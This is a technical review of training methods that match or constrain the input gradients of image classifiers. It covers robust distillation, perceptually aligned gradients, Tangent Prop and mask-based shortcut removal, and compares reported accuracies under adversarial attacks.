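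The teacher's robustness seems to explain only part of this. When the same ResNet-18 aligned its gradients with those of an ordinary ViT-S/16, the student kept 25.0% accuracy under the 0.3% attack, while its teacher kept 6.0%. The student was only 7 points behind the one trained with the robust ResNet-50. A likely reason is that a small network cannot reproduce the irregular gradients of an ordinary classifier. It then reduces the distance most by keeping its gradients near the centre of the targets, which is close to zero, so alignment acts much like a gradient-norm penalty. Shao and colleagues did not run a comparison with zero as the target.

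### What the theorem assumes

Shao and colleagues also offer a proof that a student trained this way is at least as robust as its teacher. The proof assumes that the student is perfect, meaning that every term of its training loss is zero on every example, and that both networks are linear throughout the region where the teacher's decision is constant.

The first assumption contradicts the proof, which requires the correct class to have a probability other than 1. The training loss includes the cross-entropy with the label, which is zero only if that probability is exactly 1. The loss gradients of both networks are then zero, whatever the slopes of their logits, so aligning these gradients constrains nothing.

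Even without this conflict, equal loss gradients don't imply equal Jacobians when there are three or more classes. Suppose both networks give the correct class a probability of 0.8 and two other classes 0.1 each. The loss gradient is then

−0.2∇z₁ + 0.1∇z₂ + 0.1∇z₃

Suppose the teacher's logits are constant around the image, so no nearby change flips its decision, while the student's z₂ rises by 25 per unit of movement in some direction and its z₃ falls by 25. These slopes cancel in the formula, so the student's loss gradient is zero, like the teacher's. But the student's z₁ leads z₂ by only ln 8, about 2.08, so a move of 0.1, which raises z₂ by 2.5, flips its decision. This happens even though both networks are linear and have the same outputs and loss gradient at the image. The argument does hold for two classes, where the loss gradient determines the slope of the gap between the logits.

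A second result needs no such assumptions. For any change Δ of length at most r, the losses of student and teacher satisfy

|ℓₛ(x + Δ) − ℓₜ(x + Δ)| ≤ γₛ + γₜ + ℓₛ(x) + ℓₜ(x) + r|∇ℓₛ(x) − ∇ℓₜ(x)|

where γ is the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line prediction, as in local linearity regularisation. Robustness therefore transfers when both networks classify the clean image well, their gradients agree, and both losses are nearly straight over the whole region. Aligning gradients acts directly on only one of these conditions.

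The measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this. The aligned student's gradients were at a distance of 0.59 from the teacher's, about the same as the adversarially distilled student's at 0.57. But the aligned student's γ at 8/255 was 4.9, compared with 3.0 for adversarial distillation and 2.4 for the two methods combined. These values are too large for a guarantee, because a loss of 4.9 means a probability below 1% for the correct class. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining how the methods rank than for predicting their accuracy.

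### Matching output differences instead

Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, kept the adversarial examples and avoided double backpropagation. Their indirect gradient distillation module (IGDM) is an extra loss term for existing adversarial training or distillation methods. Those methods already compute a harmful change d for each image. IGDM evaluates both networks at x + d and x − d and penalises the discrepancy between

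f(x + d) − f(x − d) for the student and f(x + d) − f(x − d) for the teacher

where f is the vector of outputs. By the Taylor expansion, this difference is 2Jd, where J is the Jacobian, plus terms of third order and higher. The second-order terms are the same on both sides of x and cancel, as in the central differences of the section on avoiding the second backward pass. Matching the differences therefore matches the slopes of all the outputs along d. On CIFAR-100 this constrains 100 numbers per image, out of 307,200 in the full Jacobian, but d is the direction in which the student is currently most vulnerable, and it changes as the student does.

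The approximation needs networks that are nearly linear around x. To check this, Lee and colleagues added random noise of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-100 images and measured the remainder of the first-order expansion in three robust teachers. It was 1.2%, 1.2% and 1.6% of the norm of the output. The remainder stayed small throughout adversarial training but kept growing during ordinary training.

This check is weaker than it looks because it compares the remainder with the whole output rather than with the change in the output. If the output has norm 10 and the noise moves it by 0.3, a remainder of 0.12 is 1.2% of the output but 40% of the change. The check also uses random noise, which is much milder than the adversarial changes that IGDM uses. The cancellation of the second-order terms helps, but IGDM is probably best understood as matching how the outputs change across the region. This is close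 to gradient matching only where the network is nearly linear.

The gains are still clear. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100 with a teacher that scores 38.8% under AutoAttack. ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD are adversarial distillation methods, and AdaAD searches for the input change on which the student and teacher disagree most. The distance and cosine are measured between the student's and teacher's input gradients on test images.

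| Base method | AutoAttack, without → with IGDM (%) | Gradient distance | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 18.86 → 29.16 | 0.452 → 0.102 | 0.389 → 0.569 |
| ARD | 24.77 → 28.79 | 0.142 → 0.101 | 0.439 → 0.571 |
| RSLAD | 26.76 → 29.78 | 0.118 → 0.096 | 0.492 → 0.582 |
| AdaAD | 28.06 → 30.32 | 0.107 → 0.086 | 0.567 → 0.643 |

Clean accuracy stayed the same or rose. The gain was largest for plain adversarial training, where only the difference term provides information from the teacher.

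IGDM lengthened an epoch from 10.6 to 11.2 minutes with AdaAD, whose attack runs through the large teacher, and from 2.3 to 3.4 minutes with a method that attacks the student alone. The second combination reached 29.34%, more than AdaAD without IGDM, which took about three times as long.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), a separate group, found smaller gains when they reran IGDM for *CARD*. They added it to AdaAD with a CIFAR-100 teacher that scored 29.2% under AutoAttack. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 27.80% to 28.17% for a ResNet-18 and from 25.55% to 27.44% for a MobileNetV2. The ResNet-18 was already within 1.4 points of its teacher, so there was little left to transfer. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 gained 0.85 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy.

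### Why direct matching did worse

Lee and colleagues also added a term to ARD that matches the gradients directly by double backpropagation, and varied its weight from 1 to 10,000. In a further control, they kept the indirect term but replaced the teacher's output difference with zero, so that the term only flattened the student's output.

| Term added to ARD | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gradient distance | Gradient cosine |
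|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 24.77 | 0.142 | 0.439 |
| Direct matching, weight 10 (best) | 61.1 | 25.33 | 0.132 | 0.453 |
| Direct matching, weight 3,000 | 51.3 | 22.85 | 0.104 | 0.441 |
| Direct matching, weight 10,000 | 43.2 | 19.18 | 0.105 | 0.404 |
| Zero target (best) | 52.2 | 25.98 | 0.118 | 0.464 |
| IGDM | 61.6 | 28.79 | 0.101 | 0.571 |

Direct matching at a weight of 3,000 brought the gradient distance almost as low as IGDM did, but the cosine did not improve. This would happen if the student shortened its gradients without turning them towards the teacher's. If the teacher's gradient has length 1 and the cosine stays at 0.44, shrinking the student's gradient from length 1.3 to 0.44 cuts the distance between the two from 1.24 to 0.90, a fall of 28%. The measured fall was 27%.

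Lee and colleagues argue that matching input gradients entry by entry fails because, like comparing two pictures pixel by pixel, it is a low-level comparison that is hard to optimise and misses the information that matters. The IGAM results on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation, since applying a discriminator to the gradients as a whole helped far more than using the squared distance.

The experiment does not rule out a simpler cause, however. A standard ResNet-18 uses ReLU, and double backpropagation ignores how ReLU's kinks move as the weights change. This is probably also why the gradient penalty in the previous section worked so much better with GELU. IGDM avoids the problem because it compares outputs at inputs a finite distance apart. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the direct test on a student with smooth activations, which would have separated the two explanations.

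Direct matching also acts only at the clean image, while IGDM reaches the edge of the permitted region. This difference probably matters less, since aligning on attacked images instead of clean ones added only 1.6 points at 8/255 in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

Shao and colleagues' results also conflict with the finding that direct matching adds almost nothing to adversarial distillation, since it added 5 to 7 points in their experiment. But their baseline was unusually weak, which left more room for any regulariser to help. Their adversarially distilled MobileNetV2 reached 20.7% under PGD-20, while the same architecture reached 52.2% in Lee and colleagues' experiments with a teacher of similar robustness. Shao and colleagues gave half the weight to the ordinary loss on clean images, which favours clean accuracy.

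The control with a zero target is the best evidence that the teacher's slopes contain something useful. Flattening alone raised robust accuracy by at most 1.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 9 points. Using the teacher's actual differences as the target raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points without that loss.

### When a more robust teacher makes a worse student

On CIFAR-10, the most robust teacher often does not produce the most robust student. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with a teacher from the top of RobustBench, which had 73.71% robust accuracy. With IGDM, the student reached 44.94% under AutoAttack, less than the 46.46% of a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher. With a less robust teacher, IGDM reached 52.55%.

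The students of unsuitable teachers overfit, with robust accuracy on the training images rising while accuracy on test images fell. The rate at which attacks transferred from student to teacher predicted this overfitting. To measure it, Lee and Chung attacked the student and checked whether the same change to the image also moved the teacher's output towards the output the teacher gives when attacked directly. This happened for 98% of training images with a suitable teacher and 20% with the 73.71% network.

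If the change d barely affects the teacher, the teacher's outputs at x + d and x − d are probably almost equal, and IGDM becomes the zero-target penalty that did poorly in the control experiment. Matching loss gradients would have a similar problem, because a very confident teacher's loss gradients are almost zero and leave little to copy.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, propose a cause. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with six robust training methods and found 5,217 of the 50,000 training images that every network got wrong. For a much larger wide ResNet, the number was 1,559. They argue that these images depend on robust features that a small network cannot represent. If a large teacher is confident about such an image, a small student can match that confidence only by memorising noise in the image, which an attacker can then exploit.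 The student does not need to memorise this noise if the teacher is unsure about the image.

They prove this for a two-layer network with two classes, where the student by construction cannot represent one of the two useful features. The proof shows that the mechanism is possible, and the evidence that it operates in real networks comes from experiments. When they replaced learnable images with unlearnable ones in up to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set, robust test accuracy fell with a confident teacher and stayed stable with an uncertain one.

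They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. Averaged over the methods, students reached 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with the teacher that was confident about the unlearnable images and 50.6% with the teacher that was uncertain about them. IGDM was the best method with both teachers, at 43.9% and 52.7%, but changing the teacher made a bigger difference than changing the method.

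In their earlier paper, Lee and Chung gave less weight to images on which the teacher stayed very confident even after the images were perturbed to fool the student. Adding this weighting to IGDM with the 73.71% teacher raised the student's robust accuracy from 44.94% to 50.34%. With the same teacher, IGDM had improved on AdaAD by only 0.4 points.

### Which ingredient carries the robustness?

Most of the students' robustness comes from training on adversarial examples. All the AutoAttack results at 8/255 come from students trained on attacked images, and ARD without a gradient term reaches 86% of the robust accuracy it reaches with IGDM. Students trained only on ordinary images either lost most of their robustness at larger perturbation limits, as on ImageNet, or have only PGD results.

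The teacher's input gradients add to this if the student learns them by matching the teacher's output differences along the attack, and if the attack also changes the teacher's outputs. Matching gradients directly at clean images has a weaker effect, and some of that effect comes from flattening the student's function, which a non-robust teacher can also cause.

The discriminator might be a substitute for adversarial examples, but the only evidence for this is IGAM. Running AutoAttack on the student that kept 43.0% accuracy under PGD-100 would test it directly. Lee and colleagues always took d from an attack, so IGDM has not been tested with a random d and a student trained only on ordinary images.

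## Do input gradients that look like images make a network robust?

Training a network to have image-like input gradients can make it more robust, but usually not as robust as adversarial training would. Some networks with image-like gradients have almost no robustness.

In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues noticed that a person can often recognise the object in an image from the input gradients of an adversarially trained classifier, while an ordinary network's gradients look like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this difference for Swin-B on ImageNet by comparing the size of the loss gradient at each pixel with how sharply the image changes there (most sharply along edges). On logarithmic scales, the correlation was −0.44 for the ordinary network, whose gradients are largest in flat areas, and +0.57 for the adversarially trained one.

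Researchers call image-like gradients perceptually aligned. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, so adversarial training is not the only method that produces them. It would be more useful if the converse held and image-like gradients made a network robust, because a matching term could then take its target from the images and would need neither adversarial examples nor a robust teacher.

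### Robustness limits alignment from below

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explained the observation with a quantity they call alignment. For an image x and a gradient g, it is

α = |x · g| / |g|

This equals the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between image and gradient.

For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w · x, robustness at x is the length of the smallest change to x that flips the sign. Such a change has to shift the score by |w · x|. The most efficient change points along w, where each unit of length shifts the score by |w|, so the smallest change has length |w · x|/|w|. Since w is the gradient of the score with respect to x, robustness equals the alignment between x and the gradient.

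Adding a constant b to the score makes the robustness |w · x + b|/|w|, which is at most α + |b|/|w|. A very robust classifier with a small constant must therefore have an aligned gradient, but an aligned gradient does not guarantee robustness. For example, if x = w = (3, 4) and b = −24, the gradient equals the image, so the alignment is 5, the largest possible for this image. But the score is 25 − 24 = 1, so a change of length 0.2 flips the decision.

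A deep ReLU network is linear only within each of its pieces. With several classes, the decision also depends on the gap between the top two logits, whose gradient may point in a different direction from the top logit's own. Etmann and colleagues estimate robustness to first order as this gap divided by the length of its gradient, and prove that the estimate is at most

α + |x| |u − v| + |β|/|g|

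Here α is the alignment of the top logit's gradient, g is the gradient of the gap, and β is the biases' contribution to the gap. The unit vectors u and v point along g and the top logit's gradient, respectively. A network can be robust without being aligned when the last two terms are large.

One study tested the link between a network's robustness and the alignment of its input gradients with the images by training networks with squared loss-gradient penalties of different strengths. On ImageNet, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. Within a single ImageNet network, however, an image's alignment had no visible relation to its robustness. On MNIST, a much simpler task, the two were strongly correlated.

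Etmann and colleagues suggested training for alignment directly by penalising |x|²|g|² − (x · g)², where g is now a logit's gradient. They warned that this term falls when the gradient turns towards the image but also when the gradient shrinks, which can make a network more robust by itself. An experiment that trains for resemblance therefore also needs to check the gradient's length.

### Gradients that pass for images

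Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, used a discriminator, as in IGAM, to train gradients to resemble images, but they did not use a robust teacher. Their method, JARN, passes the classifier's loss gradient through a single small convolution that maps it to the range of image colours. The discriminator compares the result with real training images. JARN also adds random noise to the images during training and uses the discriminator term only in the last quarter of the epochs.

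The attack was PGD. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | PGD-5 | PGD-10 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise only | 94.0 | 44.6 | 19.7 | 7.5 |
| JARN | 93.9 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| FGSM | 91.7 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| FGSM and JARN | 84.8 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 46.7 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 87.3 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 |

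JARN's accuracy nearly halved each time the number of attack steps doubled, which suggests that 20 steps were too few. Croce and Hein retrained the network with the published code and measured 0.26% accuracy under AutoAttack. One of AutoAttack's PGD variants alone, with 100 steps, cut accuracy to 2.06%. Chan and colleagues had checked for gradient masking using adversarial examples generated on another network, but that check cannot detect that an attack stopped too early.

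The JARN experiments did not measure the length of the input gradient. The JARN network's loss along the attack direction was about ten times lower than an ordinary network's, so its slope in that direction was probably smaller too. JARN also beat a plain gradient penalty in the same experiments, but the penalised network had 95.7% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD-10, so the penalty was probably too weak for a fair comparison.

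Combining JARN with FGSM examples gave far better results and took 294 seconds per epoch, against 704 for PGD training. Training on FGSM examples alone shows signs of catastrophic overfitting. JARN may have prevented this, much as GradAlign does, while the adversarial examples provided the robustness. Testing the combination with AutoAttack would show how much of its 46.7% robust accuracy holds under a stronger attack.

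### Gradients that point towards a class

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) matched the input gradient of every class's output to a target direction for each image, one that should make the image look more like that class. They used a cosine distance, which does not constrain the gradient's length, and tried two kinds of target.

The simpler kind is the difference r − x between a representative r of the class and the image x. The representative is one arbitrary training image, the average of the class, or the image in the class most similar to x. If a score's gradient pointed towards the same r at every possible image, the score would depend only on the image's distance from r. A network that matched perfectly would therefore only compare the image with one stored picture per class. Its outputs would change slowly as the image changes, but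 it would recognise objects poorly. Training matches the directions only at the training images, so the network can keep much of its accuracy.

The other kind comes from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Such a model estimates the score function, the direction in which an image's probability rises fastest. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)

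so subtracting the score for images in general from the score for horses gives the direction that makes a picture more horse-like. Ganz and colleagues computed both scores at a medium noise level, because the difference nearly vanishes at low noise and has little to do with the original image at high noise.

The robustness tests used AutoAttack. The table shows ResNet-18 accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent. In the Euclidean attack, the change to each image has a Euclidean length of at most 0.5.

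| Training | Clean | Euclidean, 0.5 | Per value, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Target: one image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Target: class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Target: nearest image in the class | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial training, per value | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

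All four targets gave robustness that survived AutoAttack, without any adversarial examples in training. But the adversarial baseline is weak. It reached 37.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the ResNet-18 that Lee and Chung trained with TRADES reached 46.5%. Ganz and colleagues also added alignment to TRADES on a wide ResNet, which raised robust accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8%. However, Croce and Hein measured 53.1% for the original TRADES network, which has the same architecture, at nearly the same perturbation limit.

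Alignment did best where data were scarce. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 43.5% robust accuracy at 4/255, against 28.3% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, alignment gave 8.2% and adversarial training 14.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the aligned network reached only 5.5%.

The method does not save computation either. Matching all ten classes requires the full Jacobian, which, according to Etmann's count, takes at least as many operations as adversarial training with a ten-step attack. On CIFAR-100, Ganz and colleagues matched ten random classes at each step.

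Raising the weight of the alignment term made the networks more aligned and more robust. The reported comparisons include accuracies but not gradient lengths, so they do not isolate the effect of gradient direction.

### Gradients that follow edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried a simpler target on ImageNet, the edges of the image itself. They penalised the cosine distance between the gradient of one logit and a map of how sharply the image changes at each pixel. At each step they drew the logit's class at random, favouring classes to which the network assigned high probability. The trained network had 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, where adversarial training reached 56.2%.

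The edge map is the same for every class, and adding the same function to all the logits changes no prediction, as explained in the first section. A network could therefore satisfy the term almost perfectly, without becoming more robust, by adding a function whose gradient is a large multiple of the edge map. Training evidently did more than that, but a shared function may account for part of the result. The correlation with edges was 0.61 for the gradient of the class logit and only 0.39 for the loss gradient, in which any shared component cancels.

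One variant matched the loss gradient to the edges, which would have closed the loophole, but training made no progress in 27 epochs. Another matched only the size of the gradient at each pixel. It produced edge-like maps, but the gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the network was not robust.

The successful term does not constrain the gradient's length, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not tabulate the length for this network. They still take the result as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

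### Where image-like gradients come from

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute input gradients that look like images to robustness against changes that make a picture stop being a natural image. They model natural images, which are a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, as a curved surface, or manifold. Slightly dimmer light keeps an image on this surface, while faint television static takes it off.

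For very small random noise, they prove that a network is insensitive to off-surface changes exactly when its gradients lie along the surface. As in distillation with noisy inputs, noise of variance s² produces a mean squared change of s²|∇f|² in an output f. If the noise contains only off-surface directions, the change is s² times the squared length of the gradient's off-surface part. Dividing the second quantity by the first therefore gives both the output's relative sensitivity to off-surface noise and the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the surface. A gradient that lies along the surface points from one natural image towards others, which would explain why it looks like part of an image.

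They also prove that the best possible classifier's gradients involve only the parts of an image that carry information about its class. A background unrelated to the label, for instance, would have zero gradient.

Ordinary training barely constrains the off-surface slopes. For example, suppose the first input has mean 0 and variance 1, the second is zero in every training example, and the labels follow 3x₁. A linear network that starts with slopes (1, 5) ends with (3, 5), because the second slope has no effect on the training loss. With a squared gradient penalty and λ = 0.1, it ends with about (2.7, 0). The penalty removes the entire off-surface slope but only 9% of the useful one, because shrinking the useful slope increases the training error, while shrinking the other does not. With λ = 1, the penalty would also halve the useful slope, as the first section showed.

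A term that acts only on the gradient's direction can also shrink the gradient. In the same example, suppose the term turns the gradient towards (1, 0) while fitting the labels keeps the first slope at 3. The second slope then drops to zero, and the gradient's length falls from 5.8 to 3. Both alignment experiments could have worked this way.

Srinivas and colleagues tested their explanation on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several robustness objectives at many strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate which directions stay on the surface, then measured how much random noise on and off the surface changed the outputs. Without regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to off-surface noise. As regularisation increased, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell steadily, while sensitivity to on-surface noise stayed about the same. With still stronger regularisation, on-surface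 sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

Resemblance was measured by comparing the networks' gradients with a diffusion model's score function, using a metric that matches human judgements of similarity well. It peaked at intermediate regularisation, where the networks were accurate and insensitive to noise that moved images off the data surface. In a further test, the letter "A" was added to MNIST images as a distraction. An adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was larger than in an ordinary network.

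Some of the evidence is indirect, because the autoencoder only approximates the surface and the noise was random rather than adversarial. Srinivas and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training produces this pattern in deep networks.

### Cause, by-product or marker?

Image-like gradients are mainly a by-product of robustness. They appear under gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and adversarial training, none of which rewards resemblance.

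Input gradients that look like images are an unreliable marker of robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that networks adversarially trained at small perturbation limits also have such gradients, and test accuracy close to that of ordinary networks, but are not very robust. By contrast, the gradients of the most heavily regularised networks of Srinivas and colleagues no longer looked like images.

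Training input gradients to look like images can make a network more robust, as the AutoAttack results of Ganz and colleagues and the edge experiment show. But the resemblance itself is probably not what protects the network. On ImageNet, the edge-trained network's class gradients followed edges slightly more closely than those of the network trained with a gradient-norm penalty (a correlation of 0.61 against 0.56), yet the edge-trained network's robust accuracy was 16.6 points lower. A more direct test would compare networks trained with and without an alignment term, matched on the length of their gradients relative to the gap between their top two logits.

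## Can a target gradient control which features a network uses?

A target gradient can make a network rely less on a feature that a person can locate, such as a coloured patch in a photograph or the background behind a bird. The target is usually zero and applies only to that feature. The best results come from tests in which researchers added the unwanted feature themselves. Making the gradient zero only at the training points often leaves the network partly reliant on the feature.

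### Zero slope along a known transformation

Adding rotated copies of digits to the training data can make a classifier insensitive to small rotations, but the copies are so alike that each adds little information, which slows learning. In 1991, Simard, Victorri and colleagues proposed in *Tangent Prop* directly setting the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to rotation.

Their method starts from a tangent vector, which lists how fast each pixel changes as the transformation begins. For a rotation, they rotate the image by a tiny angle, subtract the original, and divide by the angle. They also smooth the image so that pixel values change continuously.

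A sideways shift is easier to work out by hand. Suppose a row of pixels with values (0, 4, 6, 0) moves right by a small fraction of a pixel. Each pixel gains that fraction of its left neighbour's value and loses the same fraction of its own, so the tangent vector is (0, −4, −2, 6).

Multiplying the Jacobian J by a tangent vector t gives the slope of the outputs along the transformation. Training adds to the task loss

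μ Σᵢ |J(x) tᵢ − Kᵢ|²

where μ is a weight and Kᵢ is the desired slope along transformation i, which is zero for an invariance. A linear unit that adds up the four pixels has slope 0 − 4 − 2 + 6 = 0, because shifting the row does not change the amount of ink. A unit that reads only the third pixel has slope −2 and, with μ = 1, a penalty of 4.

Training can carry the tangent vector forward through the network, as in forward-mode differentiation, so it doesn't need to compute the input gradient. Small transformations also combine, so a network with zero slope along horizontal and vertical shifts has zero slope along diagonal shifts.

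Simard and colleagues tested Tangent Prop on 480 handwritten digits, with training sets of 10 to 320 digits and tangent vectors for the two shifts. They report an advantage over ordinary backpropagation, but give the test errors only as a graph. In a second experiment, a network with 20 hidden units learned a curve with three flat stretches. Tangent Prop converged after 1,300 passes through the training data. Training on extra points along each flat stretch took 8,000 slower passes, so Tangent Prop was about ten times as fast. Both tasks are very small by current standards.

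The constraint is local, which suits digits, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

### Right for the right reasons

Tangent Prop needs a transformation that one can compute. Often a person knows only where the trouble is. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in use, such as a hospital's tag on a chest X-ray. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a person mark such regions with a mask A, which is 1 for irrelevant inputs and 0 elsewhere. Besides the cross-entropy and ordinary weight decay, the loss contains

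λ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

where d runs over the input components and k over the classes. A mask of zeros leaves training unchanged, and a mask of ones gives a gradient-norm penalty on the whole input.

Regularisers meant to control which features a network uses penalise input gradients in irrelevant regions instead of requiring large gradients in relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be. Even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the example is far from a decision boundary.

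Summing the log-probabilities over the classes keeps the penalty active when the network is confident. With two classes, the gradient of this sum is 1 − 2p times the gradient of the gap between the logits, where p is the probability of the correct class. At p = 0.99, the summed gradient has 98% of the magnitude of the gap's gradient, while the loss gradient has 1%.

The main test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to a corner of each digit image. The shade of grey indicates the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. A small ReLU network scored 96% on ordinary MNIST test images but only 55% on the decoy version. With masks over the squares, it regained its accuracy on ordinary MNIST.

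A second dataset combined four flower measurements with 30 measurements from breast cancer samples. Test accuracy was 92%, but fell to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test set. After training with masks on the flower measurements, removing those measurements barely changed accuracy.

Masks on a small share of the training images may be enough to change which features a network uses. In a test with toy images, two rules separated the classes equally well, one based on the corner pixels and one on the top row. Without masks, the network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made it learn the other rule. When every training batch included masked images, 50 were enough.

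The penalty weight λ is hard to choose because validation data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a network that uses the shortcut scores well on both. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are of similar size. Being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but with a far larger λ the network did no better than guessing.

They also proposed a method that doesn't need masks supplied in advance. It trains a network, masks the inputs with the largest gradients, and trains again, so that each network has to find a different rule. A person then picks the most sensible rule. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the baseline accuracy.

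### Slopes between the training points

Heo, Piratla and colleagues showed in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) that these results depend on how smooth the network is. They trained a small network on points in a plane and penalised its slope along the irrelevant vertical coordinate. The boundary between the classes was vertical at every training point but curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened it, but weight decay also smooths the network's response to relevant inputs.

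They also built a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which half of each image showed the digit and the other half showed a simple coloured pattern, with the sides chosen at random. The pattern identified the digit during training but matched a different digit at test time. Average accuracy was 15.1% with ordinary training and 72.5% with the masked penalty. Adversarial training that changed only the masked pixels reached 67.6%, and combining it with the penalty reached 96.9%.

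The measured gradients help explain this. With the masked penalty, the gradient in the pattern had a median length of only 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the length in the digit, so the penalty had shrunk both. A variant of the masked adversarial training that uses guaranteed bounds instead of attacks left a much longer gradient in the pattern, 6.7, but this was only 5% of the length in the digit.

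Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest masked gradient that can occur when the masked pixels change by up to a set amount, instead of the masked gradient at the training image. Finding the exact maximum is intractable, so they estimate it with random samples, search for it with an adversarial attack, or compute an upper bound.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, the percentage of images classified correctly in the test group where the network does worst. The skin-lesion photographs often contain a coloured patch when the lesion is harmless, and the background of the leaf photographs helps to reveal whether the plant is diseased.

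| Training | Decoy MNIST | Skin images with decoy | Skin lesions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Masked penalty at the training images | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| The same, with guaranteed bounds on the output | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Upper bound on the masked gradient | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

The original penalty helped on all four datasets, and controlling the slope around each image helped more. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 20.6 points for the original penalty on the leaf dataset. The upper bound works only for small networks, so Ghitu and colleagues used the random and attack-based versions for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs with marked backgrounds.

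### Matching human importance maps

People can also mark which parts of an image a network should use. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) took its targets from ClickMe, an online game in which a player uncovers the parts of a picture that matter most for recognising it while a neural network tries to name the object. The game produced importance maps for about 196,000 ImageNet pictures.

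They first compared the maps with the gradients of 84 existing networks. Their alignment score is the rank correlation between a network's gradient map and the human map, divided by the correlation between the maps from two halves of the human players. The best network scored 38%. Among the most accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose, and the most accurate one, at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%. Half the networks did no better than a single average human map, which mostly marks the centre of the picture.

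Their training method, the neural harmonizer, compares the two maps at several resolutions. At each resolution, it rescales both maps to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, sets negative values to zero, and penalises the distance between them. Because of the rescaling, the penalty does not depend on the gradient's overall size, much like a cosine distance. Pictures without a human map contribute only the usual classification loss.

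For a vision transformer trained this way, alignment on held-out images rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. Two convolutional networks also improved on both measures, while a third improved in alignment but barely in accuracy.

The accuracy gain is less certain than the alignment gain. Fel and colleagues checked that their training recipe without the harmonizer reproduced published accuracies for the two convolutional networks that improved. They report no such check for the transformer, which gained most, even though transformers are sensitive to the training recipe.

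The loss trains alignment between gradient maps, so a separate test of behaviour is more informative. People and networks judged whether partly hidden pictures showed an animal. As more of the picture became visible, the harmonized networks' accuracy rose in a more human-like way, although they were not trained to do this.

The benefit did not carry over reliably to other tasks. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared how people, harmonized networks, and networks aligned by two other methods learned new tasks from images. Harmonizing raised task accuracy on average, but none of the three methods consistently made the networks more like people.

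### Slopes along a concept inside the network

A mask cannot isolate a feature that has no location, such as the brightness of an X-ray. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) therefore apply the penalty to the activations of a hidden layer instead of the pixels. They collect activations for images with and without the unwanted feature, compute a direction h that separates the two groups, and penalise the squared slope of the output along h. They freeze the layers below so that h keeps representing the same feature during training.

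The choice of direction matters. The usual method trains a linear classifier to detect the feature and uses its weights as the direction, but the direction that best separates two groups may differ from the one in which the activations move when the feature appears. Dreyer and colleagues measured that movement by adding the feature to images. Its cosine similarity was below 0.6 with directions from classifiers and above 0.9 with a direction based on correlations.

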